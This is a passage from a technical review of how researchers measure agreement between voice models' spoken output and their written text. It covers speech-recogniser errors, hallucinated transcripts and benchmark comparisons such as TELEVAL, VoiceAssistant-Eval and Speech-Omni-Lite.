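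Zhang and colleagues also report safety scores on URO-Bench, a benchmark for spoken dialogue. In English, the scores are 96.8 for writing and 81.6 for speech only, and in Chinese they are 96.8 and 80.8. These scores seem to compare two separately trained models, one that learned to write as well as speak and one that learned only to speak. If so, the gap of about 15 points reflects their different training and doesn't measure how often a single model refuses in writing but complies in speech.

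AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, allows a closer comparison. The same Listen-Write-Speak model scored 99.23 when the scorer received the written and spoken text together, and 94.23 when it received only the text to be spoken. If the set had its usual 520 requests, those scores correspond to four failures and 30 failures. In some of the extra failures, the spoken text could have complied while the written text refused. Others could be spoken refusals too short or informal for the scorer to recognise. Telling these cases apart would require reading the written and spoken responses side by side. This comparison again leaves out the audio.

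### Agreement on the final answer

If a question has a definite answer, researchers can extract the answer given in the speech and the one given in the text, and compare only those. vLLM-Omni, the vLLM project's software for running models that produce speech, includes an optional check of this kind. It works with Daily-Omni, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, where the usual score depends only on the model's text.

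With the check turned on, the software saves the audio of each answer and transcribes it with Whisper, by default in its "tiny" version. It then looks for an option letter from A to D in the text and in the transcript. For transcripts it also recognises some Chinese phrases, such as the equivalent of "the answer is B". The consistency rate is:

same letter / (same letter + different letter)

The formula counts an answer only if the software finds a letter in both the text and the transcript of the speech. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. The letters match in 80 answers and differ in 5, the audio is missing in 10, and the transcript contains no letter in 5. The rate is 80/85, or 94%, although the letters matched in only 80 of the 100 answers. The software prints separate counts of answers with missing audio, failed transcriptions and missing letters.

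The scoring code for the benchmark, *daily omni eval*, takes the first letter from A to D that it finds as the answer. A rule like that could mistake the first word of "A good guess would be C" for option A. A speech recogniser may also write a spoken "B" as "be" or "C" as "see", and the software would then probably find no letter and drop the answer from the rate.

Short factual answers allow a similar check without options. In the vLLM-Omni bug report on one-word answers, Qwen3-Omni was asked for the capital of the UK 30 times, and the transcripts were searched for "London". In four recordings, the model said a clearly different word or phrase, such as "lender" or "One day". In another four, it mispronounced "London", with a wrong or missing sound. The lower end of the report's 13% to 27% range counts only the wrong words, and the upper end adds the mispronunciations. Most listeners would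 probably understand a slightly garbled "London" after asking that question, so a test of meaning should arguably use the lower figure. The search also rejected transcripts that had the right word in Japanese or Korean script, which a language model judge would have accepted.

Answer agreement can miss differences outside the answer. A model could answer "B" in both speech and text but give a spoken explanation that contradicts the written one. Advice like the tablet instruction has no single answer to extract. A researcher would have to choose the details that matter, perhaps the dose, the time limit and whether the sentence permits or forbids an action, and compare each one.

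### Equal scores against a third text

Some studies score the text and the speech separately against a reference answer and then compare the two scores. In *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this with a model that transcribes the user's speech, writes a response and then speaks it. They trained and tested the model on recordings of real telephone conversations. They scored the response text and a Whisper transcript of the spoken response by how much each overlapped with what the person in the recording said next.

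The text and the speech scored nearly the same. On ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, both scored 14.2 on the Switchboard recordings and 17.6 on the Fisher recordings. Arora and colleagues conclude that the speech has similar semantic quality to the text. That may be true on average, but the scores don't show that any particular spoken answer means the same as its text.

This is because neither version has much in common with the human reply. Suppose the person said "Yeah, we had snow last week", the model's text is "We never let the dog out" and its speech is "We let the dog out." The text and the speech each share only the word "we" with the human reply, so dropping "never" doesn't change the number of shared words. In open conversation, where many replies would be reasonable, most of the words in a response could change without much effect on the score.

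Arora and colleagues also report a more direct measure, the WER of the speech, apparently against the response text. It was 13.6% on Switchboard and 12.5% on Fisher. About one word in seven or eight therefore differed, counting recognition errors, while ROUGE-1 was the same to the first decimal place.

Even those figures were measured on selected speech. For each response, Arora and colleagues generated ten recordings and kept the one whose transcript best matched the text. Without this and their other post-processing, the WER was 42.0% on Switchboard and 36.5% on Fisher. Those runs also seem to have lacked the clean voice sample that the main system imitated, but removing just that sample raised the Switchboard WER only to 15.1%. A voice model that has to reply immediately would struggle to generate ten recordings and choose the best.

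### Checking judges against people who listen

Most studies that compare judges with people concern speech recognition. Their annotators assess a recogniser's transcript against a correct one, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately withheld the audio. Such tests can show that a judge can assess differences between texts, but not whether it agrees with someone who hears a voice model's answer. A listener may miss a quiet "not" that the recogniser picked up, or understand a slurred word that it got wrong.

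Benchmarks for voice models come closer, but they test judges on other questions. *C3* (2025) reports high agreement between language model judges and humans on whether answers to spoken questions are correct. It mostly scores the models' generated text, and uses Whisper to transcribe speech only for the one model it treats as producing no text. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) had judges assess spoken conversations and found them much more reliable with annotated transcripts than with raw audio, especially for non-verbal cues. That supports transcribing speech before judging it, at least for the judges available in 2025. But transcription loses much of the tone of voice, which could turn "Sure, take ten" from advice into sarcasm.

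In *Lost in Speech* (2026), one author, a native speaker of Kazakh, compared 120 clips from a text-to-speech system with their source text because the word and character error rates for Kazakh were high. Every clip departed from the text, and the listener rated the discrepancies as minor in 61.7% of clips and major in 38.3%. Kazakh has little training data, so these rates probably don't carry over to English. With only one listener, we also can't tell how much the split depends on where that person drew the line between minor and major.

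## How much error the speech recogniser adds

Besides adding errors of its own to the WER, a recogniser can hide the voice model's errors. If the response text has "two" but the model says "ten", the recogniser may write "two" because two tablets is a more likely dose, and WER then counts nothing. For any set of answers:

measured errors = real errors − hidden mismatches + false mismatches

The recogniser can cause hidden mismatches, where the voice model says a wrong word but the recogniser writes the right one, and false mismatches, where the voice model says the right word but the recogniser writes a wrong one. These errors partly cancel out in the total count of mismatches.

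### Correct speech with a wrong transcript

Names and other rare words produce many false mismatches. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, ran three recognisers on recordings of people reading English sentences aloud. In audiobook recordings, one of the three, OWSM v3.1, missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. In a second set of recordings, with more names and numbers, it missed 3.2% of common words and 66.7% of very rare ones. For just over half of the words it missed, at least one of the other recognisers recognised the word correctly from the same recording, so the reader had probably said it clearly. A voice model that mentions unusual medicines or surnames will probably be marked wrong for words it said correctly.

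Recognisers can also standardise dialect, for example by writing "himself" when the speaker says "hisself". A voice model that spoke the dialect faithfully would then be marked as making an error.

Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, measured how many apparent speech errors are false alarms. They used a text-to-speech program to read exam questions in English, Chinese and Korean, with seven accents across the three languages. They transcribed each clip with two recognisers and kept the lower WER. People then rated about 100 clips per language from those that still showed errors. The raters judged the speech fully correct in 83% of the English clips, 86% of the Chinese and 75% of the Korean, and seriously wrong in only 6% to 8%. The sample over-represented high-WER clips, so the proportion of false alarms among all flagged clips may be higher.

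Some researchers have stopped using recognisers for difficult text. *TiCo* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue, reports that rare names in creative-writing prompts led to wrong transcripts of intelligible speech, so the team reviewed all of those clips by hand.

### Text invented over silence and noise

Recognisers sometimes write words that nobody said. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, which includes recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of the invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. Whisper invented text more often for speakers who paused for longer.

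Later studies gave recognisers audio with no speech, so any output was invented. In *AURA* (2026), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 98.0% of a set of city sounds, or 89.2% after text normalisation. The same recogniser had a WER of only 1.91% on clean speech, so accuracy on speech is a poor guide to how often a recogniser invents text when there is none. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues report a rate of 86.9% on another set of clips. But *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 40.3%, so the rate depends on the sounds, their length or the settings.

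Newer recognisers also produce text from noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25.2% of a set of noise clips, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. Whisper was tested on different clips, so the newer recognisers' lower rates don't establish that they are better.

Recognisers also produce invented text when people are speaking. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on 57,390 segments of company earnings calls and selected segments where the transcripts disagreed most. For each of the 3,611 clips in the final dataset, two annotators compared the transcripts with the audio and marked any text that had no phonetic basis in the audio, and a third settled disagreements. The share of these clips with invented text ranged from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2.

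These rates are high because Barański and colleagues chose difficult clips, but they also imply a minimum for the whole collection. Whisper large-v3 invented or wrongly repeated text in 858 clips, which is 1.5% of all segments even if it made no such errors elsewhere. The rate could be lower for a voice model's output, which is usually cleaner than a conference call.

Much of the invented text consists of stock phrases. On average, a recogniser's ten most common inventions made up 55% of its invented text, and "okay" and "thank you" were on all seven recognisers' lists. If a voice model pauses after its answer, an invented "thank you" adds two false insertions. If its response text is "Okay" but the audio is silent, an invented "okay" would give the silent reply a perfect score. Researchers can reduce the problem by removing stretches without speech before transcription, as long as they still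 record a silent answer as a mismatch.

### Wrong speech with a correct transcript

Recognisers learn which words tend to occur together, which helps them with unclear audio but also means they can correct a voice model's mistakes in the transcript. Luo and Wan (2026), in *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors*, studied this with a text-to-speech program reading Chinese news. They chose 110 cases that seemed likely to cause errors, such as sports scores and aircraft names. A reviewer listened to each recording before looking at the transcripts.

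The program misread 55 of the 110. In 46 of those, at least one recogniser wrote the expected text anyway. For example, the program read the hyphen in the aircraft name "Il-76" as a minus sign, saying "Il negative seventy-six", but the transcript still had the aircraft's name. Luo and Wan looked for cases like this, so 46 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often recognisers hide errors in general.

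The choice of recogniser made a large difference. Luo and Wan tested two more recognisers on 97 recordings with hidden errors, from this program and a second one. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B wrote the expected text for 40 of them, and Paraformer for 2. Gong's test of MiniMind-O used another model from the Qwen3-ASR family, while *TELEVAL* uses Paraformer for Chinese. Gong's scores may therefore hide more errors of this kind than *TELEVAL*'s Chinese scores.

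Luo and Wan also cut out the misread words and transcribed them without the rest of the sentence. This revealed 12 of the 19 errors by the first program that Qwen3-ASR had hidden. For those 12, the audio contained evidence of the error, but the recogniser had probably given more weight to the surrounding sentence.

A recogniser can even get words that people can't. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) had 20 people transcribe speech with background noise, before and after noise-removal programs had processed it. On the unprocessed recordings, people got 85.6% of the words right, Whisper large-v3 Turbo got 94.1%, and another recogniser, Parakeet, got 95.0%. On the output of the noise-removal program that gave listeners the most trouble, people got 69.0% and Whisper got 77.9%. So if a voice model slurs a warning, the transcript could include it even though many listeners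 would miss it.

### Control recordings

To estimate the number of false mismatches, researchers can have a person or a trusted text-to-speech program read the same response texts aloud, then apply the same recogniser and normalisation to these control recordings. If the reading is accurate, any mismatches come from the recogniser or the normalisation.

In an invented example, a voice model speaks 10,000 words and the transcript has 300 errors, a WER of 3%. A person reads the same words as a control, and the transcript has 200 errors, or 2%. Subtracting the control leaves 100 errors, or 1%, to attribute to the voice model, although other explanations fit the same measurements.

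| How the recogniser handles the voice model | False mismatches | Hidden mismatches | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the human reader | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Its voice is easier to recognise | 120 | 0 | 180 |
| Its voice is harder to recognise | 280 | 0 | 20 |
| Same as the human reader, but it repairs 50 wrong words | 200 | 50 | 150 |

The true rate could therefore be well above or below 1%. A small sample adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 words, the counts would be 30 and 20, and a gap of ten errors could easily be due to chance.

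Subtraction also removes real errors on words that are hard for both systems. Suppose the recogniser misses the same 200 words whoever says them, and the voice model mispronounces 30 of those words and 100 others. The 30 are already among the control's 200 errors, so subtraction leaves 100 errors, although the model made 130.

Borodin and colleagues' results suggest that such overlap is common. In synthetic speech, their other two recognisers found errors in 4% to 6% of the words that OWSM had missed in human recordings, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% of the words it had got right. Some of this gap may be because the same words are hard for every recogniser. Still, it is a reason not to simply leave out the words that a recogniser misses in the control. When Borodin and colleagues tried that, the other recognisers also overturned about half of the remaining errors.

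The control can be faulty. *SP-MCQA* (Tee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a WER of 8.1% for human news recordings and 5.7% for FishSpeech, a text-to-speech program, reading the same text. Subtracting the human score would give FishSpeech an error rate of −2.4%. Tee and colleagues attribute the high human score mainly to imprecise cutting of the recordings, which listening to the control recordings would have revealed.

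### A second recogniser

Recognisers with different designs and training data are less likely to make the same mistakes. Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, scored the same synthetic recordings with three recognisers. The WER was 2.06% with Whisper, 1.52% with wav2vec 2.0 and 1.92% with HuBERT. If the developers of two voice models used different recognisers, a difference of half a percentage point between the models' WERs could come entirely from that choice.

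Yu and Kang also generated several recordings of each sentence and used a recogniser to pick the best. Recordings picked by a Whisper-based recogniser looked best when scored with Whisper, and those picked by a wav2vec 2.0 model looked best when scored with a larger wav2vec 2.0 model. The same bias could affect voice models whose developers use a recogniser to choose training examples, as Qwen Team did when it ranked speech by WER. Yu and Kang recommend reporting WER from at least two families of recognisers with separate training histories.

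Researchers then need a rule for when recognisers disagree. Borodin and colleagues count a word as wrong only if all three of their recognisers miss it, and they leave out words that none of them could transcribe from the human recording. For single recordings by the text-to-speech program F5-TTS, this reduced the apparent error rate from 1.51% to 0.63%, and for another program, Kokoro, from 2.26% to 0.43%. In the main analysis, which allowed several attempts at each sentence, 29 of the 64 remaining errors were false, caused by spelling variants such as "Bessy" and "Bessie", words that sound alike, or problems in the text.

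This lenient rule, which accepts a match from any one recogniser, removes false mismatches but misses more real ones, because a single recogniser can hide an error by transcribing a misspoken word as the intended one. In Luo and Wan's 97 recordings, at least 40 of the errors would stay hidden if a match from either Qwen3-ASR or Paraformer were enough, compared with at most two if both had to match. A study could report results under both rules, since the strict one finds more errors and the lenient one raises fewer false alarms.

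Agreement between recognisers is weaker evidence when the audio has little or no speech. The seven recognisers in *HALAS* had 13 invented phrases in common, so two of them could both transcribe the same pause as "thank you".

### Asking a model to compare the audio with the text

A general-purpose model that accepts audio could compare the recording with the response text directly. Such models haven't always transcribed speech more accurately than dedicated recognisers. *SpeechIQ* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on difficult recordings from financial meetings, the European Parliament and hospitals. The recognisers had WERs of 11.2% to 14.7%, and the audio-capable models it charted had 14.7% to 20.9%. Those models included Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-Audio, which are now old, and newer ones may do better.

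General-purpose models can also invent speech. *MECAT* (2025) gave several of them two clips with no discernible speech. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B reported someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that" in one clip, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-Flash found no speech in either. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) finds that such models detect faults in synthetic speech inconsistently, and that their ability to do so depends on the prompt.

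Giving the model the response text may hide more mismatches, because the text shows it which words to expect. Luo and Wan's main recogniser, also a general audio-capable model, repaired many wrong readings even without seeing the text. Asking the model for a transcript before showing it the response text would at least avoid that extra hint.

### Checking with human listeners

People can settle many of these cases by listening, but what they find depends on which clips they hear. Wei and colleagues' raters heard only clips with a WER above zero, so they could find false mismatches but not errors that were completely hidden in both transcripts. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) describes a better design for checking synthetic questions, in which the team listened to every clip with a CER above 0.1 and to 100 clips chosen at random. The random clips were all intelligible, with nothing missing,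 but zero faults in 100 clips is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

People also transcribe the same speech differently. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compared four human transcripts of the same African American English speech and found WERs of 10% to 20% between them. In *An Improved Model for Voicing Silent Speech* (2021), two people transcribed 40 synthetic clips with WERs of 36.1% and 28.5%, while a recogniser had a WER of 42.2%. At least two people should therefore transcribe each clip, preferably before they see the response text.

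Studies that compare recogniser scores with listeners give mixed results. In de Oliveira and colleagues' experiment, Whisper large-v3 Turbo's accuracy on individual recordings had a correlation of 0.85 with people's accuracy. It made fewer errors than people did, but tended to do worse on the recordings that people also found harder. Tee and colleagues asked listeners questions about names, numbers and other key facts in news passages. FishSpeech had the lowest WER of the four programs tested, but listeners answered only 81.2% of the questions about its speech correctly, compared with 90.4% for CosyVoice 2, whose WER was 9.0%. One listener noted that FishSpeech had said "2" instead of "2,000". The recogniser probably doesn't account for all of this reversal, because part of it is likely due to WER giving every word equal weight.

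All of these comparisons used text-to-speech programs or processed recordings. Hardly anyone seems to have checked a voice model's speech-text scores against what listeners heard. *WavAlign* (2026) comes close, with human ratings of 637 spoken answers from two voice models. But the raters judged the content from a transcript and used the audio only to judge the voice, so their ratings can't show whether the spoken words matched the transcript.

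## Benchmark comparisons of how often speech and text disagree

In Yu and Kang's tests, switching recognisers changed the WER of the same recordings by about half a percentage point, while the gaps between voice models are often much larger. Two benchmarks compare the response text with the spoken output, one for 12 models and the other for 22. The same model matches best in both, but a 2026 paper reports far higher error rates for some of the models they tested.

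### Twelve models on mostly Chinese prompts

*TELEVAL* tests 11 open models and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o-Audio. About 93% of its test items are in Chinese. The consistency score is 1 − character error rate (CER) for Chinese replies and 1 − word error rate (WER) for English ones. A separate program, DNSMOS, estimates how people would rate the audio quality on a scale from 1 to 5, but it has no access to the response text.

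| Model | Speech-text consistency | Audio quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.83% | 3.46 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 98.22% | 3.49 |
| Freeze-Omni | 98.14% | 3.48 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 98.06% | 3.46 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97.86% | 3.48 |
| Kimi-Audio | 96.73% | 3.40 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 95.74% | 3.48 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 94.45% | 3.38 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 94.31% | 3.22 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 91.31% | 3.40 |
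| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 83.34% | 2.45 |
| MiMo-Audio-Instruct | 31.61% | 1.80 |

The first five models are within one percentage point of each other, which is too close to rank them with confidence because each model wrote its own answers and some answers are harder to transcribe than others. About one or two characters in every hundred differ between their text and the transcript, compared with between five and six for GLM-4-Voice.

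The two models with the lowest consistency also have the worst audio. MiMo-Audio-Instruct's quality score of 1.80 suggests that much of its audio was noisy or broken, since wrong words in a clear voice should barely lower a DNSMOS score. Its 31.61% therefore probably reflects both failed audio and altered words. The format of its text may also contribute. *TELEVAL* examined 20 of the model's weakest replies to emotional prompts and found the form of the reply at fault in 75% of them, often because the text was too structured or followed a template. Any headings or list markers in such text could add errors because nobody would read them aloud, but they wouldn't make the audio sound worse. A fault in how the researchers ran the model could explain both low scores, and no other benchmark discussed here includes MiMo-Audio to check this against.

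Someone who read only MiMo-Audio-Instruct's text would have no reason to suspect a problem. *TELEVAL* ranks the model third of 12 on basic knowledge and first on safety and morality, scoring both from the text.

Among the models that sound clear, audio quality is a poor predictor of consistency. MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Freeze-Omni have the same quality score, but MiniCPM-o's mismatch rate is more than twice as high (4.3% against 1.9%). A newer model isn't necessarily more consistent either. Qwen3-Omni's rate is 2.1%, compared with 1.2% for its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Omni.

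### Twenty-two models on English questions

*VoiceAssistant-Eval* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 open models and a later version of GPT-4o-Audio on 10,497 questions, nearly all in English. The 13 tasks include identifying music, reasoning, role-play and responding to harmful requests. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed all the speech.

Wang and colleagues call their measure a modified WER, but it counts characters. It puts both texts in lower case and removes the spaces. If the texts then have *n* and *m* characters, the mismatch is:

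edit distance / max(*n*, *m*)

The consistency score is 1 minus this value. Dividing by the length of the longer text keeps both between 0% and 100%, whereas ordinary WER can exceed 100%.

Very short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, follow a separate rule. When one text has fewer than ten characters, the mismatch is 100% if the other has more than ten and zero otherwise, even if the characters differ.

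This rule hides some of the worst errors. A model that writes "Yes" and says "No" gets a perfect score. So does one that writes "Yes" and stays silent, if the script scores the empty transcript. Qwen3-Omni's "lender" for "London" would also count as a perfect match. The rule can also penalise correct speech. If a model writes "8 planets" and the recogniser returns "eight planets", the texts have 8 and 12 characters, so the mismatch is scored as 100%.

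The formula as printed also keeps punctuation and leaves numbers as they are, so formatting marks in the response text would count as errors.

The table below gives each model's average over the 12 tasks without images, weighting each task equally, and its lowest and highest task scores.

| Model | Average consistency | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 98.1% | 93.6% | 99.6% |
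| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 97.8% | 90.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 96.4% | 91.4% | 99.0% |
| LLaMA-Omni2-0.5B | 94.9% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| LLaMA-Omni2-1.5B | 94.9% | 91.1% | 98.0% |
| LLaMA-Omni2-14B | 94.2% | 90.0% | 98.3% |
| LLaMA-Omni2-32B | 94.0% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| LLaMA-Omni2-3B | 93.8% | 86.5% | 97.9% |
| LLaMA-Omni2-7B | 93.8% | 86.3% | 97.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Omni | 91.9% | 85.7% | 95.7% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 91.0% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
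| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 90.7% | 84.3% | 94.9% |
| Freeze-Omni | 90.4% | 85.9% | 98.2% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 88.6% | 80.3% | 95.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 86.5% | 74.8% | 97.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 85.2% | 76.4% | 93.5% |
| Step-Audio (130B) | 83.9% | 67.2% | 94.6% |
| Mini-Omni | 82.9% | 71.0% | 90.7% |
| Moshika-vis | 82.1% | 78.3% | 85.3% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 81.8% | 69.7% | 90.3% |
| Moshika | 68.8% | 61.9% | 72.1% |
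| Moshiko | 65.3% | 60.4% | 70.6% |

The last two, and Moshika-vis, are versions of Moshi.

These figures come from the first version of *VoiceAssistant-Eval*. A later version, under review for a 2026 conference, seems to contain a copying error. Its consistency scores for Step-Audio are identical to those for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in every task, and its scores for LLaMA-Omni2-14B are identical to those for the 32B model. Step-Audio's score on everyday requests (the "assistant" task) is 67.2% in the first version and 96.9% in the later one. The later version also prints a "raw WER" beside each score, but this is 100% minus the score, not an ordinary WER. Its abstract adds Gemini-live-2.5-flash to the models tested, but the consistency table has no row for it.

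A model's consistency can vary widely between tasks. MiniCPM-o 2.6 ranges from 74.8% on role-play to 97.7% on harmful requests. Ten of the 22 models score highest on harmful requests, some of them tied with another task, perhaps because refusals are often short and use familiar phrases. Freeze-Omni scores 98.2% on harmful requests but only 87.6% on everyday requests, so consistency on refusals is a poor predictor of consistency on ordinary answers.

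Step-Audio, Step-Audio 2 mini, Mini-Omni2 and GPT-4o-Audio score lowest on everyday requests, many of which probably call for long answers with lists. The speech might stop before the text ends, or the formatting might count as errors, but the scores alone don't distinguish between these causes.

Using a larger language model doesn't seem to make the speech match the text more closely. LLaMA-Omni2 comes in six sizes, and the average consistency is 94.9% for the smallest and 94.0% for one 64 times larger. Between the same two models, the quality score for text answers to everyday requests rises from 21.4% to 61.1%.

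Wang and colleagues see a trade-off between natural speech and speech that matches the text, but if there is one, some models largely avoid it. They cite everyday requests, where Step-Audio 2 mini scores 90 out of 100 for natural speech and 77.9% for consistency, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scores 84 and 96.9%. But LLaMA-Omni2-7B scores 90 and 94.4% on the same task, and the three Moshi models score low on both measures.

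The benchmark's overall score is the product of its scores for the content of the text, the sound of the speech and the consistency between them. GPT-4o-Audio scores 62.7% on everyday requests (90.2% × 76% × 91.4%).

### A paper with much higher error rates

In *Speech-Omni-Lite*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) added speech to an existing model for text and images and compared the result with six other voice models. They used three English sets of factual questions (Llama Questions, Web Questions and TriviaQA) and one of open-ended requests (AlpacaEval). The reference text for the WER is each model's own text, as in *TELEVAL*, and it is compared with a Whisper-large-v3 transcript of the model's speech. The first four columns of figures below give this WER.

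Tao and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge whether each answer was correct, once from the text and once from the transcript. The last column gives the share of correct answers on Llama Questions.

| Model | Llama Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA | AlpacaEval | Correct in text → in speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.99% | 1.68% | 1.47% | 5.54% | 79.67% → 77.33% |
| LLaMA-Omni2-7B | 3.77% | 5.75% | 6.02% | 3.88% | 79.33% → 72.00% |
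| VocalNet | 2.79% | 5.01% | 4.86% | 7.43% | 83.33% → 78.60% |
| Speech-Omni-Lite | 12.49% | 22.55% | 15.04% | 23.77% | 85.00% → 73.33% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 41.00% | 10.16% | 13.14% | 29.44% | 76.67% → 63.67% |
| Freeze-Omni | 24.34% | 47.31% | 43.61% | 49.47% | 78.67% → 58.67% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 31.64% | 45.58% | 29.51% | 86.53% | 77.67% → 65.67% |

Comparing the number of correct answers in text and speech shows more closely than WER how many replies a mismatch spoils. Of the 300 questions in Llama Questions, LLaMA-Omni2 got 238 right in text and 216 in speech. At least 22 answers that were correct in text, or about 9%, were therefore marked wrong in speech, even though the model's WER was under 4%. In a short factual answer, the wrong word is often the one that matters. Some of these errors must come from the speech recogniser, which tends to miss the rare names that many such questions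 ask for.

Five models appear in all three sources. The next table gives their average mismatch in each.

| Model | *TELEVAL* | *VoiceAssistant-Eval* | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 1.8% | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 5.6% | 11.4% | 23.4% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.9% | 9.6% | 41.2% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 8.7% | 9.3% | 48.3% |

The sources roughly agree on Qwen2.5-Omni and LLaMA-Omni2 but not on the other three models. For example, Freeze-Omni's average in the last column is about 22 times its rate in the first.

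**Language.** Freeze-Omni may speak Chinese much more reliably than English, which could account for some of the gap but probably not most of it. If *TELEVAL* weighted its test sets by size, the English versions of Llama Questions, Web Questions and TriviaQA would make up about 7% of the score. At the error rates that Tao and colleagues report, those three sets alone would lower Freeze-Omni's score by about 3.2 percentage points, but it lost only 1.9 in total. Either the English sets count for less than their share, or Freeze-Omni made far fewer errors on them in *TELEVAL*. The questions in *VoiceAssistant-Eval* are also in English, and its rate for Freeze-Omni is under 10%.

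Wang and colleagues count characters and divide by the longer text, which usually gives lower figures than WER. But the two formulas give similar results when speech is only missing. If a model says the first half of its answer perfectly and then stops, both give a mismatch of about 50%. The choice of formula matters more when the speech has wrong or extra words.

If the scripts failed to normalise numbers and symbols, correct speech would count as wrong. The same procedure gave Qwen2.5-Omni a WER of 0.99%, so it can't be badly wrong for every model, but such failures would raise the WER more for a model that writes more digits or list markers. The number of correct answers is better evidence, because GPT-5 would be unlikely to reject an answer just because "8" had become "eight". Freeze-Omni still fell from 236 correct answers on Llama Questions to 176. Much of what it wrote was missing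 from the transcripts or different in them.

Longer answers give the speech more time to break down or hit a time limit. This fits the results for Baichuan-Omni-1.5, whose WER reaches 86.53% on AlpacaEval, where answers are probably longest. It fits Freeze-Omni less well, because that model's WER is almost as high on the factual questions in Web Questions.

Freeze-Omni's high WER seems most likely to come from speech that stops early. Its audio averages 4.25 out of 5 on UTMOS, an automatic measure of how natural speech sounds, so what it said was probably clear. Comparing its WER with the share of correct answers it lost also suggests missing speech. When errors are scattered, a single wrong word can spoil an answer, so the share of correct answers lost should be higher than the WER. On Llama Questions, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 2.9% of its correct answers with a WER of 0.99%, and LLaMA-Omni2 lost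 9.2% with a WER of 3.77%. Freeze-Omni lost 25% with a WER of 24%, and on Web Questions it lost 45% with a WER of 47%. That is roughly what would happen if some of its replies were almost entirely missing and the rest were nearly perfect.

Baichuan-Omni-1.5 shows a similar pattern on AlpacaEval. Its audio scores 4.30 for naturalness, but its share of acceptable answers falls from 64.14% in text to 13.92% in speech. A limit on audio length would produce clear speech that contains only the start of each answer. Comparing word counts would test this, because transcripts of cut-off audio would be shorter than the texts.

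GLM-4-Voice needs a different explanation. On Llama Questions its WER is 41%, but it lost only 17% of its correct answers, so many of its errors didn't affect whether the answer was right. Extra speech would cause errors like these. If answers averaged 15 words, six replies out of 300 with 300 extra words each would add 40 percentage points to the WER. A few such replies could also explain why the WER is four times higher on Llama Questions than on Web Questions, although both ask for facts. Differences in number format could have a similar effect.

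The three teams may also have run the models differently. *TELEVAL* has every open model pick its most probable token at each step, which the other two may not do. Tao and colleagues fed speech in 640-millisecond chunks to the models that accepted it that way, to match their own model. They also couldn't reproduce GLM-4-Voice's speech recognition results and took them from its original paper, so they may not have had that model working as its developers intended.

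Freeze-Omni's 41% and 1.9% are therefore better read as results of particular set-ups than as fixed properties of the model. A bad setting can still cause a real mismatch. If a developer sets the audio length limit too low, users miss the end of long answers while the log contains the full text.

Speech-Omni-Lite is the only 2026 model in these comparisons, and the rest date from 2025 or earlier. Its average WER of 18.46% makes it less consistent than several of the older models, so this one result gives no sign that the problem is disappearing.

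### Thinker-talker and interleaved models

The developers' reports describe Qwen2.5-Omni as a thinker-talker model and GLM-4-Voice as an interleaved one. The classifications of other models come from Tao and colleagues' review of the field, which lists Freeze-Omni, LLaMA-Omni2 and VocalNet as thinker-talker models. Tao and colleagues build Speech-Omni-Lite the same way. Their review also places Qwen3-Omni among models in which a separate decoder produces speech tokens from the language model's hidden states, which amounts to the same design. It groups GLM-4-Voice with a Xiaomi model, presumably MiMo-Audio, as single networks that generate both text and speech tokens.

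The thinker-talker models do better on *TELEVAL*, where all four are in the top five. Their mismatch rates are 1.2% to 2.1%, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Voice and 68.4% for MiMo-Audio-Instruct. The gap is narrower on *VoiceAssistant-Eval*, where Freeze-Omni beats GLM-4-Voice by less than two percentage points. The order partly reverses in Tao and colleagues' results, where Freeze-Omni has a higher average WER than GLM-4-Voice.

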